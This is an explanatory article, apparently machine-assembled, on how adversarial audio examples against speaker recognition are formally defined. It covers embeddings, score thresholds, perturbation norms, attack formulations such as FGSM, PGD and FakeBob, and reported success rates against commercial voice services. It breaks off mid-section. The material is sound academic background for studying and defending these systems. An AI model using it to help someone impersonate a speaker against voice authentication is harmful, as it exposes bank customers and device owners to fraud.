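# Adversarial audio examples in speaker recognition: the formal definition

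## What does a speaker recognition system take in, and what does it decide?

Speaker recognition is the automatic identification of people by their voices. Telephone banks can use it to verify callers, home devices to tell household members apart, and forensic examiners to compare recordings. An adversarial audio example is a recording that an attacker has changed slightly so that a speaker recognition system attributes it to someone who did not speak it. The definitions of a slight change and a successful attack depend on the form in which the system receives sound and the outputs it can produce.

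### A recording as a point in space

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. Speech is commonly recorded at 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), though telephone speech often has only 8,000. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which attacks a speech-to-text system, treats a recording as a vector x of N samples, each a signed 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Other software divides every sample by 32,768, which gives fractions between −1 and 1. The sound stays the same, but a limit on the size of a change has to be stated with its scale, because 33 steps on the integer scale equal about 0.001 on the fractional one.

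One second of speech is then a list of 16,000 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, 16,000 numbers fix a point in a 16,000-dimensional space. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) used six-second excerpts, each with 96,000 samples, in the last stage of training a current system.

Software mixes two sounds of equal length by adding their lists number by number. A perturbation δ is therefore a list as long as the recording x, and x + δ is the changed recording. If each of the 16,000 samples in one second of speech may go up by one integer step, go down by one or stay the same, that second has 3^16,000 variants, a number with more than 7,600 digits. At ordinary volume, hardly anyone could tell one of these variants from the original.

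### From the waveform to a speaker vector

A person who says the same word twice produces two quite different waveforms, so comparing them directly would be of little use. A speaker recognition system first computes a much shorter vector that should depend on the speaker and little else. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) introduced a widely used network of the same name for computing this vector, and *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still names it as a typical choice.

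A three-second recording, for example, may contain 48,000 samples. The software cuts it into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, which makes about 300 windows. For each window it computes 80 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which compactly describe how sound energy is spread over low and high frequencies, on a scale that roughly follows human pitch perception. It then subtracts each coefficient's average over time, which removes much of the constant effect that a microphone or telephone line has on the sound. The result is a table of about 300 by 80 numbers.

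The neural network takes in this table. Its first layers combine each window with its neighbours and with averages over the whole recording. A pooling layer then computes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation over time for each resulting feature. The learned weights can differ between features, so a feature that shows in vowels can draw on different windows than one that shows in consonants. Pooling produces the same number of values for a three-second recording as for a thirty-second one. A final layer reduces these values to 192 numbers, which form the speaker vector, usually called an embedding in the literature.

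Desplanques and colleagues trained the network to distinguish 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech from online videos. They added six altered copies of each training recording, with background noise, echo, a different tempo or lossy compression, so that the network would become less sensitive to such changes. After training, the layer that classifies recordings by training speaker is no longer needed. The layer before it produces a vector for any voice, including voices not in the training data.

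The older design on this plan is the x-vector, described in *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018). It starts from 24 spectral features per window, and its early layers process at most 15 windows at a time. Its pooling layer takes a plain mean and standard deviation, and the resulting vector has 512 numbers. A separate statistical model, probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), compares two such vectors. It returns the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the pair if one person produced both, divided by its probability if two people did. The earlier i-vectors come from a purely statistical model of speech. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) describes how networks with a simpler comparison, the cosine, have since overtaken both.

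The well-known FakeBob attack (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *Who is Real Bob?*, 2019) succeeded in 99% of targeted attempts against open-source systems. But those systems used older methods, namely i-vectors, x-vectors with PLDA, and a statistical method that predates both.

### Score and threshold

Before a system can recognise anyone, that person has to enrol by recording some speech, and the system stores the resulting speaker vector. When a new recording arrives, the system computes its vector too and compares the two. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them:

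cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖₂ · ‖b‖₂)

where ‖a‖₂ is the ordinary length of the vector a. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point the same way score 1 however long they are.

The result is the score S. If S reaches a threshold θ, the system treats the two recordings as coming from one speaker. The scale of S varies between systems. A cosine cannot exceed 1, while a PLDA score is a logarithm with no fixed maximum. Desplanques and colleagues rescale their cosines by comparing each recording with up to 1,000 other speakers. A threshold or a gain in score from one system therefore cannot be applied to another.

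### Identification and verification

The task determines how the system uses its scores. In **speaker verification**, the user claims to be a particular enrolled speaker, and the system accepts or rejects the claim. In **closed-set identification**, the user makes no claim, and the system always names the enrolled speaker with the highest score, even when the voice belongs to a stranger. In **open-set identification**, the system names the enrolled speaker with the highest score only if that score reaches the threshold, and otherwise rejects the voice as unknown.

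Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have enrolled, the threshold is 0.60, and a new recording scores 0.31 against Ana, 0.52 against Ben and 0.18 against Chloe. A closed-set system identifies the speaker as Ben. An open-set system rejects the recording, and so does a verification system if the speaker has claimed to be Ben. An attacker who wants to pass for Ben has therefore already succeeded against the closed-set system, but must raise the score against Ben by 0.08 to pass the other two. Chen and colleagues treat open-set identification as the general case. It becomes verification when only one speaker is enrolled, and closed-set identification when the threshold is so low that every voice passes.

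### The equal error rate

A system with a threshold θ can make two kinds of error. In his dissertation, *X-Vectors*, Snyder (2020) defines a miss as a pair of recordings from the same speaker that scores below θ, and a false alarm as a pair from different speakers that reaches θ. Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and false alarm rate are equal. At that threshold, a system with an EER of 1% rejects one genuine user in a hundred and accepts one stranger in a hundred.

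Desplanques and colleagues reported an EER of 0.87% for the larger version of ECAPA-TDNN on the standard test set of VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech from online videos. The best published figure in the comparison by Borodin and colleagues is 0.29%, for ReDimNet2, a network with fewer parameters. These figures depend on the test. When Borodin and colleagues gave the public version of ReDimNet2 random four-second excerpts instead of whole recordings, they measured an EER of 1.60%, though they do not attribute the entire gap to length. Further training on seven collections of speech reduced the EER to 0.35% on the same excerpts.

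Nobody in these tests is trying to deceive the system. The false alarms come from pairs of people whose voices the system happens to score as similar, so we can infer very little from a low false alarm rate about what a deliberate attacker can do. Borodin and colleagues also ran a stress test with 26 kinds of filtering, noise and compression, in which their training cut the EER from 7.21% to 1.99%. This is useful evidence about performance on bad telephone lines, but an attacker searches for the change that misleads this particular network, and random distortion will rarely produce it.

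θ is also conventionally set at the threshold that gives the EER. Hwang and colleagues mention this as one standard criterion, along with choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted cost of misses and false alarms. A bank that worries more about accepting impostors than rejecting real customers would set θ higher than the EER threshold, and every attack would then need a higher score to succeed.

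### What sets an adversarial example apart

In older attacks, an impostor imitates the victim's voice, replays a recording of it, or uses software to synthesise new speech in it. All of these present the victim's voice or a copy of it, and a good copy may also fool a human listener. An adversarial example starts from a different recording, usually of another speaker, and has to stay close to it. Chen and colleagues include this requirement in their description of the attack, in which the system should recognise the target speaker while ordinary users still recognise the source speaker.

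Hwang and colleagues make the same distinction, and their own attack belongs to the other category. They use a speech generator and the scores the system returns to search for any audio that scores high enough against an enrolled speaker, and they report success rates of up to 91.65% with 50 queries. Since the audio need not resemble any given recording, there is no original from which to measure a distance. Some attacks combine the two categories. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who first synthesise the victim's voice and then perturb the result so that it also gets past a detector of synthetic speech. The perturbation is adversarial in the usual sense, but the recording it starts from already imitates the victim.

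How an attacker finds a perturbation depends on their access to the system. An attacker with white-box access knows the network and all its parameters, and can calculate how changing any single audio sample would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit recordings and observe the outputs. The spectral features offer no protection in the white-box case, since Carlini and Wagner carried the calculation back through the feature extraction to the individual samples.

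Authors define black-box access differently. Chen and colleagues use the term for an attacker who sees scores as well as decisions. Their FakeBob attack submits slightly different versions of a recording and uses the scores to estimate how to change it next. Against one commercial system, it needed fewer than 2,500 queries on average. Kamel and colleagues would call this grey-box access and keep "black-box" for attackers who see only an acceptance or a rejection. Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, used no queries. They trained a substitute model, made adversarial examples against it, and played them to smart devices from Apple, Amazon and Google, with success rates between 47.9% and 58.3%.

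### Measuring the size of a change

To say that x + δ stays close to x, one needs a number for the size of δ. The most common choices are the Lp norms. For a perturbation with n samples, three of them are:

- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L1 adds up all the changes regardless of sign. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two recordings as points in space, and L∞ registers only the largest change to any one sample. The general rule is to raise each absolute change to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root; as p grows, the largest change comes to dominate the sum, and L∞ is the limit. With only three samples one can work the norms out by hand:

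| Perturbation δ | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −3, 6) | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (6, −6, 6) | 18 | 10.4 | 6 |

L∞ is the same in all three rows, although the last perturbation changes every sample by the full amount and the second changes only one. In one second of audio, which has 16,000 samples, changing a single sample by 6 gives an L2 norm of 6, while changing every sample by 6 gives about 759. Carlini and Wagner based their audio measure on L∞ because most work on images used it.

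Carlini and Wagner expressed the size of the perturbation in decibels, a logarithmic unit for the ratio between two levels. The value in decibels is 20 · log₁₀ of the ratio for amplitudes, or 10 · log₁₀ for energies, since energy grows with the square of amplitude. Ten times the amplitude is 20 dB more, and twice the amplitude is about 6 dB more. A decibel figure needs a reference, and Carlini and Wagner compare the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the original recording. If the speech peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 100, the perturbation is at −40 dB. In their first experiment the average was −31 dB, which means a perturbation peak about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech peak.

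## How is an adversarial audio example defined, and must the perturbation be the smallest?

Once a norm measures the size of a change, an adversarial example has a short formal definition. In the version that Duan and colleagues give for speaker recognition, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ in a search space Ω such that

f(x + δ) = y_t and D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε, with y_t ≠ y.

The definition does not rank the perturbations that meet these conditions, so a larger δ counts just as much as a smaller one. Some papers also require the smallest perturbation. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020), which deals with image classifiers, counts an adversarial example as successful only if the perturbation is minimal. Other papers give a formula for the smallest perturbation but then use an algorithm that does not look for it. The definitions with and without the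 minimality requirement are easy to confuse because they agree on whether an attack is possible within a given bound, but they generally lead to different recordings.

### The symbols

- x is the original recording and δ the perturbation, as before.
- f is the whole speaker recognition system, from the waveform to the final decision. It returns a label, not a score. The label may be an enrolled speaker, an acceptance or a rejection.
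- y is the label that f gives to the unchanged recording, and y_t is the target label, which the attacker wants instead.
- Ω is the set of perturbations open to the attacker before any limit on size. It might contain, for instance, every δ that keeps x + δ within the range a sound file can store.
- D is the distance between the original and the changed recording. Duan and colleagues mention Lp norms and also measures built on auditory features.
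- ε is the bound, the largest distance allowed.

The condition y_t ≠ y rules out the trivial case where the system already gives x the target label and δ = 0 would be a successful attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, require only that the target differ from the correct label. They note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time and the attacker may pick the easiest wrong label, the attack needs no change in the other 20% of cases. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the closed-set system made such a mistake without any attack when it took a stranger for Ben.

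### What the listener hears

The formula doesn't directly require that the perturbed recording still sound like the original speaker to a listener. Suppose the attacker has a recording v of Ben's voice that is as long as x. The perturbation δ = v − x turns x into v exactly, and the system will probably answer "Ben". With a large enough ε, this δ meets both conditions, although the attacker has only replayed Ben's voice. Only a suitable choice of D and ε excludes such cases.

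Authors state that requirement in words, some more strictly than others. Chen and colleagues ask only that ordinary users still recognise the source speaker, so a loud hiss over Ana's voice could meet their definition. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, require that a person cannot tell the two recordings apart. They checked this with an ABX test, in which a listener hears samples A and B, then a third sample X that repeats one of them, and has to say which. Eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs and were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both recordings in each pair had passed through the same lossy reconstruction, so the test isolates the effect of the perturbation from the damage done by the reconstruction.

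Carlini and Wagner use the similarity requirement to exclude hidden voice commands, which are sounds that a speech recogniser transcribes as words but a person does not recognise as words.

### Four problems under one name

To find a suitable δ, the attacker turns the definition into an optimisation problem. This usually takes a loss J(x + δ, y_t), a number that falls as the system comes closer to giving the target label. Papers on adversarial examples contain at least four such problems, all with δ restricted to Ω:

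| Problem | Quantity to minimise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-distance | D(x, x + δ) | f(x + δ) = y_t |
| Bounded | J(x + δ, y_t) | D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε |
| Penalty | J(x + δ, y_t) + c · D(x, x + δ) | none |
| Decision-only | D(x, x + δ) if f(x + δ) = y_t, otherwise infinity | none |

The minimum-distance problem comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the image closest to x in L2 distance that the network would assign to a chosen class, with all pixel values between 0 and 1. They noted that more than one image might be closest. Against one network for handwritten digits, their perturbations changed a pixel by 0.065 on average (as a root mean square) and caused errors every time. On the same network, random noise of 0.1, about 50% stronger, caused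 no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the digits. Much of the early surprise came from this contrast, and measuring the smallest harmful change was the natural way to express it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) instead starts with a limit on the perturbation's size. An ordinary digital image stores 256 brightness levels, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should therefore ignore a perturbation if every individual change is smaller than that. The paper sets this kind of limit, an L∞ bound, in advance, and the attacker does as much harm as possible within it. The paper's attack is untargeted, so it raises the loss of the correct label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss of the target label y_t. In both cases, the perturbation has to stay within the bound but doesn't have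 to be the smallest that works.

Kreuk and colleagues applied the bounded problem to speaker verification. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, credit them with the first successful attack of this kind on a speaker recognition system. Kreuk and colleagues maximised the loss for the correct answer, subject to a bound on the p-norm of the perturbation. Their x is a sequence of spectral features, so their ε of 0.2 to 0.3 limits the change to those features and does not directly limit the change to the waveform. With full access to the network, they raised the rate at which it accepted impostors from 1.46% to 69.76% with one kind of feature, and from 4.88% to 94.63% with another. When they rebuilt audio from the altered features and gave it to a network that used the other kind of feature, the rate rose from 16% to 46%.

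Duan and colleagues call the penalty problem a common formulation for white-box attacks. It has no hard limit on the distance, and the constant c sets the weight of distance relative to the loss. The higher c is, the more the formulation favours quiet perturbations that may fail over effective ones that may be loud.

The decision-only problem suits an attacker who learns only whether the system accepted or rejected the audio. It is the minimum-distance problem written on one line. A perturbation's value is its distance if it produces the target label and infinity otherwise, so both problems have the same solutions. The search is difficult because every failed attempt has the value infinity, however close it came, and the attacker can't tell from a failure what to try next. The attacker can instead start from audio that the system already accepts and move it towards x in small steps for as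 long as the system keeps accepting it. Duan and colleagues cite a decision-only attack that needs more than 10,000 queries.

Some papers distinguish between these problems. *AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023), which describes an attack on speech recognition, presents the minimum-distance and bounded problems as different formulations. Chen and colleagues say they chose to minimise the loss rather than the perturbation because this is fast. The survey by Lan and colleagues defines an adversarial example as one whose perturbation has a norm below ε and gives the bounded problem as its formula, so the definition and formula match.

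The 2025 survey by Kamel and colleagues defines an adversarial example differently in its text and its formula. The text describes a perturbation that causes an error under a constraint bounded by ε. The formula minimises ‖δ‖ subject to the wrong label and does not include ε. The survey then presents two algorithms as ways to solve this formula, but both require ε and are designed for the bounded problem, so they generally do not return the smallest perturbation.

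### When the attacker can reach the label

The mix-up does less harm than one might expect, because the minimum distance determines whether an attack can succeed within the bound. If d* is the smallest distance at which a perturbation in Ω produces the target label, the attacker can reach that label within ε exactly when d* ≤ ε.

If some δ produces the label at a distance of at most ε, then d* ≤ ε, because d* is the smallest distance at which any perturbation produces the label. Conversely, if d* ≤ ε, the perturbation at distance d* produces the label and lies within the bound.

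This assumes that a smallest distance exists. For digital audio, it does whenever any perturbation works, because a 16-bit recording of fixed length has only finitely many variants. Chen et al. and Lan et al. use the strict bound D < ε, so the condition becomes d* < ε under their definitions.

An attacker who knew d* would thus know whether an attack is possible under any bound ε. If d* is 0.0015, an attack is possible with ε = 0.002 and impossible with ε = 0.001. Conversely, an attacker who could always solve the bounded problem could find d* by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the interval in which d* must lie, which halves the interval each time. Ten such steps narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

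This works only if the loss is lowest where the system outputs the target label. Suppose an attacker wants a closed-set system to identify a speaker as Ben, and the system assigns probabilities to Ana, Ben and Chloe. One perturbation gives Ben 0.45 and Ana 0.50, so the system outputs "Ana". Another gives Ben 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each, so it outputs "Ben". A loss that depends only on Ben's probability is lower for the first perturbation, so an attacker who minimised it within the bound could miss the second, which succeeds. A loss that compares Ben's probability with the highest of the others avoids this problem.

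### The smallest perturbation depends on the norm

A case small enough to solve by hand shows what d* looks like. Take a closed-set system with two speakers, Ana and Ben, and a recording of only three samples. Ana's score is 0.7 higher than Ben's. Assume that the system is linear, so that a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) closes the gap by

3δ₁ − 4δ₂ + 0δ₃.

The weights are (3, −4, 0), so raising the first sample favors Ben, raising the second favors Ana, and changing the third has no effect. The label changes from Ana to Ben when the weighted sum reaches 0.7, if a tie counts as Ben.

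Under L∞, no sample may change by more than some amount r. The attacker does best by raising the first sample by r and lowering the second by r, which closes 3r + 4r = 7r of the 0.7 gap. So r must be at least 0.7/7 = 0.10.

The L1 norm measures the total absolute change across all samples. Changing the first sample by one unit shifts the score by 3, and changing the second by one unit shifts it by 4, so the smallest perturbation changes only the second sample. Shifting the score by the required 0.7 then takes a change of 0.7/4 = 0.175.

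Under L2, the shortest step that closes the gap is in the direction of the weight vector, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum can never exceed the length of the weights times the length of δ. The weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so a step of length r in that direction closes 5r of the gap. Closing the whole gap of 0.7 therefore requires r = 0.7/5 = 0.14.

| Perturbation δ | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
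|---|---|---|---|
| (0.084, −0.112, 0) | 0.196 | **0.140** | 0.112 |
| (0.100, −0.100, 0) | 0.200 | 0.141 | **0.100** |
| (0, −0.175, 0) | **0.175** | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Each of these perturbations closes the gap by exactly 0.7, and each is the smallest by one norm but not by the other two. An L∞ bound of 0.105 allows (0.100, −0.100, 0) but excludes the L2 solution, whose largest change is 0.112. An L2 bound of 0.1405 allows the L2 solution but excludes (0.100, −0.100, 0), whose L2 norm is about 0.1414. "The smallest perturbation" therefore has no meaning unless the norm is specified.

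Even after a norm is chosen, several perturbations may tie for smallest. Under L∞, the attacker can also change the third sample by up to 0.10 without affecting the score or the norm, so (0.100, −0.100, 0.100) is as small as (0.100, −0.100, 0). Szegedy and colleagues allowed for such ties by choosing arbitrarily among the closest images.

### Why tiny changes add up

Three samples need fairly large changes, but real recordings are much longer. Suppose the gap is still 0.7, but the recording has 16,000 samples, each with a weight of 1, which is smaller than either active weight in the three-sample example. Raising every sample by r closes the gap by 16,000r, so r need only be 0.7/16,000, or about 0.000044. On the 16-bit scale, this is about 1.4 steps out of 32,768.

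The L∞ minimum has fallen to 0.000044 and the L2 minimum to 0.0055, but the L1 minimum has risen to 0.7. If one sample had room for the entire change, an attacker who minimised L1 could put it all there, which would produce a click.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a perturbation of size ε per input can change the output by εmn. The perturbation's L∞ norm stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the output grows in proportion to n. They concluded that many inputs and roughly linear behaviour are enough for a model to have adversarial examples, and that it need not be highly nonlinear.

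However, the perturbation has this effect only if the change to each sample has the right sign. If each of the 16,000 samples moves up or down by 0.000044 at random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average and typically about 0.0055 in magnitude, 126 times smaller than with the aligned perturbation. This is the linear version of what Szegedy and colleagues had seen with random noise.

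Speaker recognition networks do not have equal weights, and they are only roughly linear, and only over short distances. Still, the effect seems to be similarly large in these networks. Kamel and colleagues report that Joshi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of x-vector systems to nearly zero without changing any sample by more than 0.001.

### The fast gradient sign step

For a linear loss, the bounded problem with an L∞ limit has an exact answer that takes one line to compute. Write the loss as

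J(x + δ) = J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where g is the gradient, the list of numbers that tell how fast the loss rises when each sample rises. The bound allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, regardless of the others. The attacker can therefore minimise each term gᵢδᵢ separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is −ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is ε. Together these choices are

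δ = −ε · sign(g)

and they lower the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Nothing inside the bound can lower it further.

In the three-sample example, the loss is the remaining gap, 0.7 − 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. Its gradient is (−3, 4, 0), so with ε = 0.105 the step is (0.105, −0.105, 0). This reduces the gap by 0.735, and the system outputs "Ben" by a margin of 0.035. The smallest perturbation is (0.100, −0.100, 0). The step overshoots it because it changes every sample by the full ε, except where the gradient is zero. With ε = 0.09, the step reduces the gap by only 0.63, and the attack is impossible because no perturbation within that bound does better.

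Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method and wrote it with a plus sign because they wanted to raise the loss of the correct label. Carlini and Wagner give the targeted version, with a minus sign, and stress that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. Kreuk and colleagues derived the same step for speaker verification by replacing the network's loss with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that matches the loss's value and slope at x.

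The step is also exact for logistic regression, a classifier that passes one linear score through a fixed rising curve, because whatever moves the score most also moves the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of normal digits and 99% after a step with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. A neural network has curved regions where the linear estimate is wrong. Against one network that recognises all ten digits, a step with the same ε caused errors on 89.4% of the images. If the step fails, a better perturbation within the same bound may still succeed.

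### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent. The attacker

1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current recording;
2. moves every sample by a small amount α against the sign of its gradient;
3. pulls back any sample that has left the allowed range;
4. repeats until the label changes or a set number of steps has passed.

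The third instruction is the projection. Under an L∞ bound, it limits each sample separately. If a sample was originally 0.300 and ε is 0.002, it must stay between 0.298 and 0.302, so a step that takes it to 0.3025 is cut back to 0.302. The attacker also clips any value outside −1 to 1 so the result remains a valid recording. Under an L2 bound, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

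On the linear example, this procedure does no better than the single step. With α = 0.04, the first two samples move to 0.04 and −0.04, then to 0.08 and −0.08, and reach the same limits of 0.105 and −0.105 on the third step. Repeating the step helps when the gradient changes between steps, as it does in a neural network.

FakeBob follows this scheme with a gradient estimated from the system's scores. Before each step, it makes 50 noisy copies of the current recording and averages the added noises, weighting each by the loss of its copy. The sign step and the clipping remain the same, with ε set to 0.002 in the main experiment. FakeBob therefore shows that a successful perturbation exists within 0.002, but it was not designed to determine whether one exists within 0.001 for the same recording.

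### What the penalty problem can miss

Attackers like the penalty problem because it has no condition on the label and standard software handles it well. To find the smallest perturbation, the attacker tries different values of c. Szegedy and colleagues did this with a line search and the L-BFGS optimiser, and Carlini and Wagner describe a bisection that raises or lowers c after each attempt.

The method works on the linear example if D is the squared L2 norm. The solution for a given c is then the weight vector divided by 2c. The gap to close is 0.7. At c = 30, the perturbation contributes only 0.42 and fails. At c = 10, it contributes 1.25, far more than necessary. At c of about 17.9, it contributes exactly 0.7, and the method returns (0.084, −0.112, 0), the L2 minimum.

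With a neural network the sweep can pass over the best solution. Imagine that only three candidates exist, and that the system gives the target label whenever the loss is 6 or less:

| Candidate | Distance | Loss | Loss + c · distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| P | 2 | 6 | 6 + 2c |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 1 + 3c |

P is the smallest perturbation that works, but no value of c gives it the lowest total. P's total is lower than Q's only when c is above 5, and lower than that of no change only when c is below 2. As the attacker lowers c, the solution jumps from no change to Q at c = 3, so the attacker reports a minimum perturbation size of 3 when the true minimum is 2.

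A convex loss would not allow this. Between any two points, a convex loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. Two thirds of the way from no change to Q, at distance 2, the loss could therefore be at most 4. That point would be better than P, so P could not have been the smallest successful perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues state that their method gives the exact answer for convex losses but only an approximation for neural networks. With a network, the optimiser may also settle in a local minimum for any single value of c, which adds to the error.

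Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, state the minimum-distance problem for speaker recognition but train on a different objective. They train a small network to produce perturbations for any recording, and its loss is a weighted sum of a term for the speaker label, a term for the size of the perturbation and a term that keeps the speech sounds recognisable to a second network. Perturbations below a tolerance of 0.01 add nothing to the size term, so that term does not push them to become smaller.

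Their untargeted results on 462 speakers depend heavily on the weights. Without any penalty, the system misidentified 99.7% of sentences at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 18.56 dB. A size weight of 1,000 lowered the error rate to 96.5% and raised the SNR to 56.39 dB, while a weight of 2,000 gave 86.7% and 57.79 dB. Adding the speech-sound term with a weight of 1 to the size weight of 1,000 gave 99.2% and 57.20 dB, both better than with the size weight of 1,000 alone. The decibel figures are safe to compare only with one another, because the printed formula squares the energy ratio and so would double the usual value. None of these settings guarantees the label for an individual recording, as the minimum-distance problem would, and a successful perturbation may not be the smallest possible.

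### An attack gives only an upper limit

An attack that succeeds with some δ proves that d* is no greater than the distance of that δ, but a failed attack proves nothing about d*, since a better search might have succeeded. Carlini and Wagner say that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and that only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

Carlini and Wagner's main case is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, which suggested that attackers would now need much larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Most of the apparent gain had come from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

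Computing d* exactly is impractical for a neural network of realistic size. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the minimum-distance problem as non-convex and NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Exact methods exist for some kinds of network, but they require too much computation for large, normally trained ones. The same paper reports that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the minimum.

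The size of the estimate depends on the attack. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the L-BFGS search produced smaller distortions on images than either the single or the repeated fast gradient sign step. A similar pattern appears with speech. Kamel and colleagues summarise a comparison by Jati and colleagues in which the Carlini–Wagner attack gave a higher SNR than the single and repeated sign steps. Part of the difference in SNR arises because the attacks solve different problems. The Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to reduce the distance, while the sign steps are designed to reduce the loss within a distance limit, and nothing in that objective favours staying below the limit.

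These are reasons to leave minimality out of the definition. Under the strict reading, nobody could confirm that a recording is an adversarial example without computing d*, which is infeasible for most systems. The recordings from FakeBob and from Kreuk and colleagues would probably not qualify, even though they deceive the systems they attack. The minimum distance is better understood as a property of the system and the recording that measures how much the recording can change before its label does. The definition by Duan and colleagues needs only a recording, a label and a distance, all of which anyone with access to the system can check.

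### On the decision boundary

There is also a practical reason not to want the smallest perturbation. If the scores change smoothly and Ω permits scaling δ down slightly, a minimal δ puts the recording exactly on the decision boundary, the surface in the space of recordings where the label changes. Ben and Ana then have equal scores. To see why, suppose a minimal δ gave Ben a score clearly above Ana's. The attacker could multiply every sample of δ by 0.999, and Ben's score would still be higher. This quieter perturbation would have a smaller norm, so δ could not have been minimal.

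Slight noise can change the system's output for a recording on that boundary. In the three-sample example, the perturbation (0.100, −0.100, 0) reduces the gap by exactly 0.7, to zero. If noise then lowers the first sample by 0.001, the gap rises to 0.003 and the system outputs "Ana" again.

Saving the file can have the same effect. In the example with 16,000 samples, the L∞ minimum raises every sample by 1.4 steps on the 16-bit scale. A 16-bit file stores only whole steps, so each change becomes one step. The perturbation then closes 0.49 of the gap instead of 0.7, and the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker has to raise at least 6,938 samples by two steps and the others by one, so the smallest successful perturbation that the file can store has an L∞ norm of 2 steps.

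A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone alter the samples far more than rounding does. Chen and colleagues therefore add a constant to their loss so that the attack can push the score well past the point where the result changes. They found that recordings made this way deceive other systems more often but require a larger perturbation.

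## What is the target label when a system can also reject a voice?

An attacker can only choose a target label y_t that the system can return, so its possible values depend on the task. Some tasks include rejection among these labels, but closed-set identification does not. The condition y_t ≠ y is also ambiguous when the speaker has never enrolled or when the system already mislabels the unchanged recording.

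### The three decision rules

Let G be the group of enrolled speakers and Sᵢ(x) the score of recording x against speaker i. Argmax means the speaker with the highest score.

- Closed-set identification: f(x) = argmaxᵢ Sᵢ(x)
- Open-set identification: f(x) = argmaxᵢ Sᵢ(x) if maxᵢ Sᵢ(x) ≥ θ, otherwise "reject"
- Speaker verification: f(x) = "accept" if S(x) ≥ θ, otherwise "reject"

If Ana, Ben and Chloe have enrolled, the target label y_t has three possible values in closed-set identification and four in open-set identification, which adds "reject". In verification it has two, "accept" and "reject".

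With only two labels, a targeted attack is the same as an untargeted one. If a verification system rejects x, the only wrong label is "accept", so both attacks aim for it. This is why Chen and colleagues count 40 attack scenarios for FakeBob. They combine targeted or untargeted attacks, same or different gender, two ways of delivering the audio, three tasks and two kinds of system output. That gives 48 scenarios, from which they remove eight duplicate verification scenarios.

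In open-set identification, getting a recording identified as a chosen speaker is considerably harder than getting it identified as any enrolled speaker. Chen and colleagues sent 100 perturbed recordings to Microsoft Azure's open-set service, which had rejected the originals. The service identified 26% of them as the chosen speaker and 41% as some enrolled speaker.

### The open-set margin

Leaving ties aside, an open-set system outputs the target speaker t exactly when the target's score reaches the larger of θ and the best rival score. FakeBob's loss is built on the difference, which is the open-set margin:

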